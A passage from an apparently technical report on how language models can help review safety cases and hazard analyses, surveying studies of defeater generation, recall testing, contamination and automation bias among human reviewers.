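A script can't detect a link that the safety case's writers forgot to draw. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained programs to predict links from the text of the elements and the surrounding structure. For human-written cases, they counted a prediction as correct if the writers had drawn that link. The best program scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it ranks every real link above every false one. Three small language models given only the text scored 0.51 to 0.59. A link-prediction program could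 point out a test report that probably belongs under another claim. But it learns from the links that people drew, including the bad ones, and Ikhwantri and Marijan say that their method does not assess the quality of an argument.

### Dividing logic from judgement

In many safety cases, the lower claims make the upper one likely but do not imply it, so a reviewer has to judge every step. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to confine that judgement to fewer places. As far as possible, the lower claims should together imply the one above, with any extra condition stated as a separate claim.

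In the vessel's case, a program can confirm the step from one in 100 to one in 10,000 once the engineers have added the claim that the channels fail independently. Someone who knows the plant's valves and deposits has to judge whether that claim is true. People also have to judge what the evidence shows. The test records show how fast the valves closed on the day of the test, but the case depends on how fast they will close in service.

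Assurance 2.0 also requires the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that the search for defeaters has been thorough enough that no further information is likely to change the decision. No program can certify this, because it would have to account for what nobody has thought of.

Before a program can check the logic, someone has to translate the claims into a formal language, and the translation can change their meaning. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro reduce 285 claims from real safety cases to a subject, a verb and an object, and then turn the results back into ordinary English. Of the rewritten claims, 101 matched the originals directly and another 148 had the same meaning. In the other 36 (13%), the meaning had changed or part of it was missing. In one, "internal and external non-nominal conditions" had become "postulated" ones.

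Translating back into English doesn't reveal every error. Some of the claims were only phrases, such as "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply a verb. If it chooses "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed", the English version will also say "is adequate". A reader may accept the change because the original has no verb to compare it with. The logic check would then start from a much stronger claim than the author made.

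### How well language models find defeaters

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for all the claim's defeaters. The claims came from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. The model received no other information about either system. Experts had already written 123 defeaters for these claims, and two of the researchers judged whether the model's answers matched them.

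GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. For the drone, it also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the experts had not listed. One was interference in flight that the drone has to keep dodging, such as attacks by birds.

These figures measure recall. Gohar and colleagues do not report what share of the suggestions were worth reading, although they mention redundant and far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints. A prompt that asks for every defeater encourages a long list, which is more likely to contain the experts' items.

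The misses matter more than a count of them would show, because the model had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One claim concerned what happens when the collider's protection system loses a 10 MHz signal. The experts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output assumed it was. A review of the vessel with the same weakness could contain many objections about how the pressure sensor fails but none about whether its reading represents the pressure in the whole vessel.

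Khakzad Shahandashti tested GPT-4 Turbo on nine fragments of safety cases, eight of them from the same collider case. The model first answered 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation, and two experts rated the answers 1.40 on average, where 1 is totally correct and 5 is incorrect. (NASA's objection to such quizzes applies here too.) It did much worse when it had to write defeaters. Two assessors rated how reasonable these were, again with 1 as the best score:

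| Prompt | Reasonableness (1 is best) | Semantic similarity to the experts' defeaters (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No example, no description of the system | 4.72 | 0.63 |
| One example, no description of the system | 2.94 | 0.64 |

Adding one example to the prompt raised the rating from close to "unreasonable" to "moderately reasonable", but the similarity score hardly changed. A project that chose its prompt by similarity score would have seen little difference between the prompts with and without the example.

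The studies of GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo measured different things, so the better-looking results for GPT-3.5 don't show that it performs better. A list can include most of the experts' defeaters even if most of its entries are unreasonable.

The experts' lists are also a limited test. By Khakzad Shahandashti's classification, 16 of the 20 defeaters in the nine fragments rebut a claim, and only two undercut an inference. Many describe a component failure, such as a magnet losing its power supply, which a good hazard analysis should already have found. The results therefore show little about whether a model would detect a faulty step in the reasoning, such as the multiplication in the vessel's case.

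### A trial with practitioners

Marsha Chechik's group at the University of Toronto tested the method with people who build safety cases. Their tool describes an argument to GPT-4 and asks for defeaters that state what is wrong, where in the case, and why. In one of two evaluations that Viger (2025) summarises in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% gave concrete information on all three points, and about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

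In the other, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases. They found its suggestions clear and easy to review and added about 32% of them to their cases. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from people, so either alone would have missed a sizeable share. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

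This is the most relevant result for a project because the users decided what was worth keeping. But the trial was small, and adding a defeater to a case does not prove that the defeater exposed a real flaw. Practitioners would also have had reason to reject a valid objection that the case already answered, so the other 68% were not all false alarms.

Someone has to read the rejected objections too. If judging one takes three minutes, 100 objections take five hours and yield 32 to keep, or about nine minutes for each one kept. That time is well spent if one of the 32 is the sticky deposit, but not if all 32 are requests for more detail about the test records.

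### Reviewing a whole case

Yu and colleagues asked models to carry out all four GSN review steps, not just look for defeaters. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four published cases five times with each of three types of prompt, producing 960 reviews across the four steps. No reference list of flaws existed, so two researchers agreed on guidelines, and one of them then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

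DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, with an average score of 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review. In the criticism step, where it had to look for defeaters, its objections were specific and well explained (1.1 for informativeness) but only moderately helpful (3.0 for usefulness), so a busy reviewer could easily mistake a detailed objection for an important one.

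One type of false alarm arose because the models had not received the other documents that safety cases refer to, so they reported these references as problems. A project can avoid many of these false alarms by supplying the documents. The models also missed some claims openly marked as undeveloped.

The models' overall verdicts are of little use. On a scale where 1 means a perfect case, the average scores for every model, prompt and review step fell between 2.5 and 3.75, so a reader learns little about a particular case from a verdict of "moderately correct".

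### Automatic scoring of objections

If sorting objections takes too long, a second program could score them first. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) tried this on the Toronto group's defeaters. They used the scores two human reviewers had given each part: 0 for missing or unacceptable, 1 for generic, and 2 for specific and reasonable.

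The reviewers often disagreed. When scoring why a defeater mattered for the cruise control, they agreed in 42 of 75 cases (56%), about what chance would produce. Across both systems and all three parts, their kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, moderate agreement at best.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained small classifiers mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike and tested them on the ones they disagreed on. They report an average F1 of 0.84 for one of the best versions. This figure appears to count a classifier's score as correct if it matches either reviewer's. The same version had an F1 between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately.

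The difference arose because the classifier gave the top score of 2 in 169 of 184 ratings (92%). On the disputed defeaters, the reviewers had used only 1 and 2 for the two parts it rated, so whenever they disagreed, a 2 matched one of them. A filter that gives the top score this often would save the vessel's engineers almost no reading, although Rohlinger and colleagues see the classifier as a way to reduce subjectivity.

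A more useful filter might remove duplicate objections and objections about components the vessel does not have. Both are easier to define than quality, and an engineer can check a sample of what the filter removed.

### Why a critic is a safer first use than an author

Viger argues that a model's errors create false doubt when it criticizes a safety case and false confidence when it writes one. In one of his examples, an engineer asks a model whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model's answer is that infrared sensors make it safe, but the car has none. In a safety case, that answer would falsely support a claim. If the model were looking for flaws instead, it might produce the objection that dirt could cover the infrared sensors, and an engineer who knows the car would delete it. If the model misses a real flaw, the case is no worse than before.

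This is a good reason to start with criticism, but the last point holds only if people review the case as carefully as they would have without the tool. Bloomfield lists reduced scrutiny among the drawbacks of using models to look for defeaters, and warns that the search can replace actual thinking. Engineers are especially tempted to review less when the tool reports no serious objections. They may spend an afternoon on the vessel's case instead of three days, and the missed deposit then leaves the project worse off.

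The aviation rules for tools make the same distinction. A critic that only adds objections is like a tool under criterion 3, whose results count only for the check it performs. If the project shortens another review because the critic found nothing, criterion 2 applies. The safety case also shouldn't cite a clean report as evidence unless someone has measured how many flaws the critic misses.

Mistaken objections can also cause harm. For example, if a model flags that vapour could escape through a vessel's vent, engineers might fit a shut-off valve there. If someone then leaves the valve closed, the vessel cannot release pressure. Engineers should therefore investigate an objection before changing the design. Too many objections are also a risk, because a reviewer who has rejected dozens of weak ones may reject a valid one out of habit.

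The advantage disappears when people read only what a tool selects. Viger's group is also testing whether models can identify the parts of a safety case that a design change affects. So far, this has worked in tightly constrained updates, such as replacing one standard pattern with another. If the tool misses an affected claim and the engineers rely on its list, nobody rereads that claim. Such a tool therefore needs much stronger evidence of reliability than one that only raises objections.

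### When the writer and the reviewer share blind spots

Suppose a language model drafts the vessel's hazard list and misses 20% of the hazards. If a second model catches 80% of those, 4% of the hazards are still missing. But if the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge, it may catch none of the hazards the first one missed. Two models from one family are likely to share gaps because their developer may have trained them on much of the same material. A model from another company may share some of those gaps too.

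Most of the evidence about the size of this effect comes from other tasks. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar errors across providers. The 60% figure does not apply directly to safety reviews, which are not multiple-choice tests, but it is still a reason not to count a second model's approval as independent confirmation.

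In a closer parallel, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own wrong specifications. Reviewing its own work was therefore worthwhile but far from sufficient.

Bloomfield compared the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini listed for a report on HARDENS, a demonstration protection system for nuclear reactors. Both lists covered much the same core risks, such as incomplete requirements and faulty tools. Gemini raised more doubts about the safety case itself, and ChatGPT added the lack of version control. Neither named the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though both identified its general class. He warns that shared training data make the two lists less independent than they look, which affects any estimate of how many defeaters both missed.

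Models that disagree in their scores may still miss the same flaws. In Yu and colleagues' study, agreement between the four models' overall scores was close to chance (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). But those scores show how severely each model marked a case, not which flaws it found. Two models could give the vessel's case a 2 and a 4 and both overlook the deposit.

A reviewing model can also pick up a writer's habits from its training data. When Ikhwantri and Marijan trained their best link predictor only on cases written by GPT-4o, its score on human-written cases fell from 0.86 to 0.67. Part of the drop may come from their method, because GPT-4o also added the links to the generated cases after writing them. A vendor that trains a reviewing tool on generated safety cases should still show that the tool works on human-written ones.

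The same two researchers found that a program could tell human-written from GPT-4o cases with 97% accuracy, but always answering "generated" would have scored 85%, because 61 of the 72 test cases were generated. The added links may also have made the generated cases easier to detect. Even a perfect detector would only identify the author, and a project does better to record which model wrote each part so that it can choose a suitable reviewer.

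Using a model from another company is an easy precaution, but it also matters what the reviewing model is given. If it receives only the finished argument, it sees only the facts the writer chose. In Liu and Gao's code audits, models often accepted false assurances that they could have disproved from the code they were given. The vessel's reviewer should therefore receive the drawings, test records and incident reports, and list possible causes of overpressure before it sees the draft. It might then find a note about residue in the valves that the writer left out. If nobody has recorded the residue, changing the model won't help, and the objection has to come from someone who has cleaned the valves.

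## Measuring how much a tool misses

To calculate a tool's recall, an engineer needs a complete list of the real hazards, and no project has one. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before a system enters service that an analysis has found everything, because some failure modes show up only in incidents years later. Testers therefore use substitutes for the complete list:

| Test design | Source of the right answers | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
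|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an expert analysis | A list that engineers wrote for the same system | The tool finds what those engineers found | Hazards that the engineers missed don't count |
| Seeded hazards | Hazards that the testers build into a design | The tool rarely misses hazards of that kind | Seeded hazards may be easier to find than real ones |
| Later accidents | Accidents that happened after the model's training data ended | The tool can foresee dangers that turned out to be real | There are few cases, all of which ended in an accident |
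| Parallel analysis | Lists that separate teams, or a team and a tool, wrote independently | The lists overlap enough to suggest that few hazards are missing from all of them | The lists may share the same gaps |

Suppose the reaction vessel's engineers list 40 hazards, and a tool finds 20 of them plus 10 others. The tool's recall against the engineers' list is 50%. The 10 others may be errors or real hazards that the engineers missed. Someone who doesn't know which list each entry came from should therefore judge all the unmatched entries on both lists.

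To seed a hazard, a tester could redraw the vessel's relief line to pass through a valve that an operator can close. For a tool that reviews finished safety cases, the tester could delete loss of cooling from the hazard list, along with traces of it elsewhere, such as a cooling-water alarm. Seeding comes from software testing, where Mills proposed it in 1972. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites the objection that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Hazards that teams discovered late, for example during commissioning, make better seeds because at least one team missed them earlier.

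Accident records can show what people miss as well as what tools miss. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared 22 incidents involving two antibiotics with the FMEA tables that two English hospital teams had written for the same drugs. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type in the incident database. The incidents came from the three years before the analysis, so the teams missed failures their own hospitals had already recorded.

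A language model given the same test should receive only drawings and procedures from before the accident. A description written afterwards may reveal the answer, since few people would mention a low point in a feed line unless it had caused trouble. The judges also need a rule against vague entries, because an entry such as "human error" would match a large share of accidents.

### How far human teams differ

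A tool that finds half of the hazards on an expert list may be no worse than a second team of experts. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing for one British defence contract. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard and spent similar amounts of time. An independent auditor compared the logs halfway through, and a second did so at the end without seeing the first auditor's results. The table also includes the two hospital teams, who worked in parallel.

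| Teams | Entries on each list | On both lists | Share of all different entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, halfway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 39% |
| Defence contractors, at the end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 76% |
| Hospital teams | 50 and 50 | 17 | 20% |

Some differences between the two lists were legitimate because the contractors' designs differed. Others were probably omissions. One contractor did not list excessive vibration, and the other did not list inadequate ventilation.

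The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports better agreement. In its own experiments with equally expert teams, the findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. It gives no further details, so these figures are weaker evidence than the defence comparison.

Experts also disagree about severity. The two contractors gave the same rating to 23 of their 35 shared hazards, but two hazards were "negligible" on one list and "catastrophic" on the other. Both ratings can be right. In one case, one contractor's design used more toxic materials than the other's. Siddique's example is a robot arm that moves unexpectedly, a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of a person with dementia. A test of severity ratings therefore has to specify the setting.

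A test of a hazard tool should include a second human team, so that the tester can compare how many of the first team's hazards the tool finds with how many the second team finds. A majority vote is a poor way to settle whether a disputed hazard is real, because the one expert who has worked on the equipment may be right. The tester should instead ask each expert how the hazard would cause harm, and report the score with and without the hazards still in dispute.

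### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of hazards from two independent hazard lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

In the vessel example, the people find 40 hazards, the tool finds 30, and 20 are common to both lists. The tool has found half of the people's hazards. If it finds the same share of all hazards, its 30 are half of the total, which is therefore 60:

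total = (people's list × tool's list) ÷ hazards on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards out of an estimated 60, so about 10 are on neither list. The people's estimated recall is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the tool's is 30 out of 60, or 50%. With such small numbers, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70 for the total, so the number missing from both lists could be anywhere from almost none to about 20.

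The result also depends on who matches the entries. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. For the vessel, a strict judge who accepted only 16 matches would get an estimated total of 75, while a lenient judge who accepted 24 would get 50. Invented hazards also distort the estimate. If 6 of the tool's 10 extra entries are false, the correct calculation is 40 × 24 ÷ 20 = 48. An expert should therefore remove false entries before estimating the total.

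The most serious problem is that the formula treats all hazards as equally easy to find and the two searches as independent. Suppose the vessel has 80 hazards, and 20 of them depend on unusual features of the site that neither the people nor the tool would identify. The people find 40 of the other 60, the tool finds 30, and 20 are common to both. The formula again gives 60, because hazards that neither search can find don't affect the counts it uses. The two searches found 50 different hazards, so the formula implies that they missed 10, but they actually missed 30.

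Less extreme cases have the same bias. When the people and the tool both tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the unusual ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. Giving the tool the engineers' notes has the same effect. If the tool instead covers mainly equipment and the people mainly procedures, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture on inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Inspectors search a document separately, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many defects remain. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method with NASA software professionals, using requirements documents whose defects were already known. The typical estimate was too low, and no version was accurate enough with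 fewer than four inspectors. With four or five inspectors, the recommended versions, which account for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%.

Comparing people with one tool gives only two lists of findings. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, simulated that case for code inspections and reached a more positive conclusion. The best model for two inspectors allows for differences in their ability. It worked well when its assumptions held, and relying on its estimates led to better decisions than a policy of never reinspecting. For the vessel, it is sensible to treat an estimate of 10 missing hazards as a reason to keep looking, but a low estimate would not be a good reason to stop.

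### How many seeded hazards are enough

Suppose a tool misses 1% of hazards. It finds any one seeded hazard with probability 0.99, and all of *n* independent ones with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299. A tool that misses 1% or more would find all 299 seeded hazards less than 5% of the time. If a tool does find all 299, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such hazards.

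| Claim, with 95% confidence | Hazards needed if the tool finds all of them | Hazards needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |

Smaller tests provide much weaker evidence. A tool that finds all 20 hazards in a vendor's demonstration could still miss up to 14% of hazards. The tester also has to decide in advance how many hazards to include and how many misses to allow, because extending a failed test until the tool passes weakens the claim.

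The calculation applies only if the seeded hazards resemble a random sample of those the tool will face in use. If a third of a plant's real hazards arise during start-up and cleaning, about a third of the seeds should too. The sample should also include hazards that involve several components, human actions or features specific to one site, and these should be as hard to find as those in real work. The tool should receive the project's usual documents, with their old drawings and missing pages, instead of a tidy description written for the test. The person who chooses the hazards should not know what the tool is good at.

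The 299 hazards also have to be roughly independent, so they can't all come from one vessel. A tool that ignores cooling will miss every cooling hazard in a plant, so a tester learns little more from ten of them than from one. A common correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of hazards per plant and *r* is how strongly results within a plant are correlated. With 10 hazards per plant and *r* = 0.1, the 299 hazards are equivalent to only about 157 independent ones. If the tool finds all 299, the tester can then claim that it misses at most roughly 2% of hazards, instead of 1%.

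Even a valid 1% counts every hazard equally, so the tester should also report misses by severity.

Few companies could assemble 299 representative hazards for one type of plant. More could support a claim that the tool misses fewer than 5% or 10% of hazards, which is more useful than an unsupported claim of 1%.

### Contamination

A model's training data may include the STPA Handbook's examples, well-known accidents and safety cases from academic papers. Testers call this problem contamination.

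One precaution is to test a tool on problems whose answers nobody has published. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had language models look for security flaws in a large program in real use. The source code was public, but nobody had disclosed the flaws at the time of the test, so the models could not have memorised a list of them. They may still have seen the code or similar flaws. Plant owners can often run a stricter test because their drawings are private.

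A tester can also change a known case so that the published answer becomes wrong, for example by moving the shut-off valves in a familiar plant. If the model still gives the published answer, it is probably relying on memory. For tests based on recent accidents, the tester has to switch off web search and check that no similar accident happened before the training data ended. The test cases should also stay private afterwards, because if a vendor trains on them, its next model will have an unfair advantage.

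### Repeated runs and pooled models

A language model can list different flaws each time it runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software twice. On average, one run found 68% to 91% of all the flaws that the same combination found across its two runs.

Pooling results from different models can find more flaws. All the combinations together found 265 confirmed flaws, but the best combination found only 60.4% of them in two runs, and only one model found 14.3% of them. The 60.4% overstates recall, because the 265 exclude any flaws that every model missed.

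Pooling also collects more false entries. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) cites an earlier study that compared the lists of requirements from different runs by dividing the number of entries on both lists by the number on either. For the vessel, this would be 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. Runs of one model scored 0.40 to 0.60, and 0.65 to 0.79 after the researchers removed invented entries. Valid entries therefore recurred more often than invented ones, so the number of runs that list a hazard can help reviewers decide which entries to read first. It is a poor reason to delete an entry, because a hazard that only one run lists, such as a deposit in both valves, may be real.

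Average recall doesn't show whether pooling results from several runs will find more hazards. Suppose a tool finds 90% of seeded hazards per run. If every hazard has a 90% chance of being found in each run, two independent runs together find 99% on average. If the tool always finds the same 90%, more runs add nothing. A tester should therefore run each case several times and report how often the tool found each hazard.

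Consistent answers can all leave out the same thing. Lybeck and colleagues asked an assistant based on GPT-4o for the stiffness of a nuclear alloy, wording the question three different ways. The answers ranged from 207 to 211 gigapascals, all reasonable at room temperature. The assistant never mentioned that stiffness depends on temperature, although it falls to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,100 °C.

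With seeded hazards, a tester can count how many hazards all the models miss. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measures this kind of shared gap in cancer care. The researchers counted how many of nine models got each of 2,005 test items right, and defined the shared gap as the items that no model got right. They also built up a set of models one at a time, each time adding the model that got the most remaining items right. If a third model finds almost none of the vessel's seeded hazards that the first two missed, the engineers should use people or new information to find the hazards still missing.

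### When a test result expires

A test result applies to the combination of model, prompt and input that was tested. Galea Curmi and Wilde replaced a minimal prompt with detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect. The number of flaws found, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for a small Gemma model but by 2% for GPT-5.5, which was within normal variation between runs. A project team therefore can't assume that a prompt that improves one model's results will improve another's, or that the old miss rate still holds after the model, prompt or input changes.

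A prompt can also make the output both more consistent and shorter. In Tetteh and colleagues' analysis of their own tool, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini averaged 143 slots for unsafe control actions over three runs without special rules, with a standard deviation of 26. With the full set of rules, they averaged 97, with a standard deviation of about 2. An engineer who looked only at consistency would prefer the full rules without checking whether the missing third mattered.

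Input format also affects how much a tool misses. If a plant switches from scanned drawings to an exported list of components, the export may leave out the handwritten note about residue in the valves. The project should repeat the test after such a switch, as it should after changing the model or prompt.

To notice changes, a project can record the same details of each run as Tetteh and colleagues' tool does, namely the model, its random settings, and digital fingerprints of the prompt rules and the system description. A changed fingerprint shows that the text is different, but not whether the difference matters. Output can also vary when the record is identical, because a vendor may process the same request differently. A private set of 59 seeded hazards would make a practical retest. If the project's tool finds them all, the project can again claim a miss rate below 5%, but not below 1%.

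Scores from 2023 to 2025, whether high or low, are weak evidence of how many hazards a model of late 2026 will miss. Newer models were far better at the flow simulations but still poor at rating car hazards, so progress on one task doesn't guarantee progress on another. Rerunning an old public test on a new model may not settle the question, because the answers may since have entered the model's training data.

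The older studies are still useful for deciding what to test. Invented evidence, lost site details and false "not applicable" entries are all good candidates for seeded cases. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* argues that pooling helps because runs and models differ, so the benefit should recur with newer models. That is reasonable, but a project team still has to measure how large the benefit is for its own tool.

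### A minimum test report

A buyer or assessor should ask for at least the following:

| Item in the report | Reason to ask for it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, prompt, input format and access to search | The result applies only to this combination |
| Number and types of systems and hazards, who chose them and how | To judge whether the test resembles the intended use |
| Dates of the cases, the end of the training data, and where the answers appeared | To judge the risk of contamination |
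| Who wrote the answer list, and how far a second expert team agreed with it | To compare the tool with people |
| The rule for matching entries, with examples of close decisions | A lenient rule can raise recall |
| Every missed hazard, with its severity and how often it appeared in repeated runs | To see whether the gaps are dangerous and whether pooling would help |
| The highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence | A perfect score on a small test proves little |
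| Number of false entries and the hours people spent reviewing the output | A very long list can achieve high recall at a high cost |
| Changes that require a new test, and the date of the last one | To know whether the result still applies |

If a vendor can't supply the list of missed hazards because the tool missed none in the test, the assessor should first check how many hazards the test included and who chose them.

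## Arranging the human review

Many plans for using language models in safety work rely on an engineer to review the model's list of hazards and find any it missed. If the engineer finds them, even a tool that misses a third of a plant's hazards does little harm. But experiments in other fields suggest that people often overlook what a machine has left out, and that they overlook more if they see its output before thinking about the problem themselves.

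### What reviewers overlook

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They steered a symbol onto a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events, but it missed six and gave wrong instructions for six others. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

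On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68 without the aid. The aid improved average performance but made students much worse at catching its omissions, and catching omissions is the main reason to have a reviewer.

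Skitka tested remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Adding a second person, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" made no difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Experienced reviewers are less likely than novices to follow wrong suggestions from an AI, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions,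 so these figures show how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product gives it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but its bad advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

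Reviewers can make such errors without being lazy or trusting the tool blindly. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines a tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers learn from experience that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer, so they have good reason to search those areas less. They may also demand stronger signs before acting on something the tool has not marked, and checking its false alarms takes time away from searching. The tool increased some readers' errors on some cases, and could do so even when they said they distrusted it. Telling the reaction vessel's engineers to be sceptical is therefore unlikely to be enough.

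The largest of these experiments involved office work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers corrected 82% of the typos, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the task's rules. Someone reviewing a hazard list mostly faces errors that require this kind of understanding.

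In one experiment, half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggested figure, which led them to reject fewer wrong figures than the other half did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, against 66%). The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it did not measure how much the suggestions themselves affected accuracy.

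In a field experiment with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) compared work done with and without AI. Siddique reports that AI improved the consultants' performance on some tasks but lowered it by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

Some studies have found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that did not tested experts on tasks from their own work, while most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The few studies that found the bias in experts doing realistic tasks had weaker evidence of it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no stake in a task make less effort to check. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of studies, and the radiologists were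 experts doing a familiar task.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a program could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it does not show whether they noticed what the chatbot had left out.

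No published experiment seems to have tested whether safety engineers find the hazards that a tool misses. Siddique calls for such studies. The closest is a trial in which practitioners used the Toronto group's defeater tool, but it recorded which suggestions they accepted and did not track the flaws they overlooked. For now, engineers have to rely on evidence from pilots, doctors and office workers.

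### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way a machine's analysis narrows an engineer's own thinking. The paper, from March 2026, describes four mechanisms and gives each a number for the share of the engineer's ability that remains:

| Mechanism | Example from the vessel | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The tool sorts hazards by equipment, so the engineer doesn't think about cleaning procedures | 0.8 |
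| Attention allocation | Checking the listed hazards takes up 70% of the review | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The engineer thinks of a deposit in the valves but drops the idea because the tool did not list it | 0.7 |
| Time compression | The manager cuts the analysis from 40 hours to 24 because the tool was so quick | 0.6 |

Siddique chose these values to illustrate a moderate effect, and nobody has measured them in safety work. Multiplying them gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, so the engineer keeps about a tenth of their ability to find what the tool missed.

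Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of all hazards and the tool finds 65%. Out of 100 hazards, the tool lists 65 and misses 35. Working without the tool's list, the engineer would find about 30 of those 35. With the list in front of them, they find only about 3, so the final analysis contains 68 hazards instead of the 85 that the engineer would have found alone. As a formula, with H for the human's share, A for the tool's share and s for the ability that remains:

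share found = A + (1 − A) × s × H = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

### Four working arrangements

This machine-first arrangement is the usual one in research on language models for safety analysis, according to Siddique, who compares it with three others. In the independent arrangement, the people and the tool each analyse the system without seeing the others' work, and a lead engineer merges the lists. In the clerical arrangement, people do all the safety reasoning and the tool only formats text, fills in templates and adds cross-references. In the human-first arrangement, the engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the tool what is missing.

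| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first | A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − s × H)^k] | 0.68 |
| Independent | 1 − b − (1 − ρ) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − A) | 0.88 |
| Machine as clerk | H × (1 − e) | 0.84 |
| Human first | H + (1 − H) × a × (1 − r) × A | 0.90 |

In these formulas, k is the number of people. In the second, ρ = 0.3 describes how strongly the analysts' gaps are correlated. The share of hazards in a blind spot common to everyone, including the tool, is b = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The clerk's errors affect a share e = 0.015 of the hazards. In the last formula, the engineer accepts a share a = 0.7 of the tool's correct additions, and r = 0.3 is the share of its ability that the tool loses because the engineer's list steers it.

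### Testing the arithmetic

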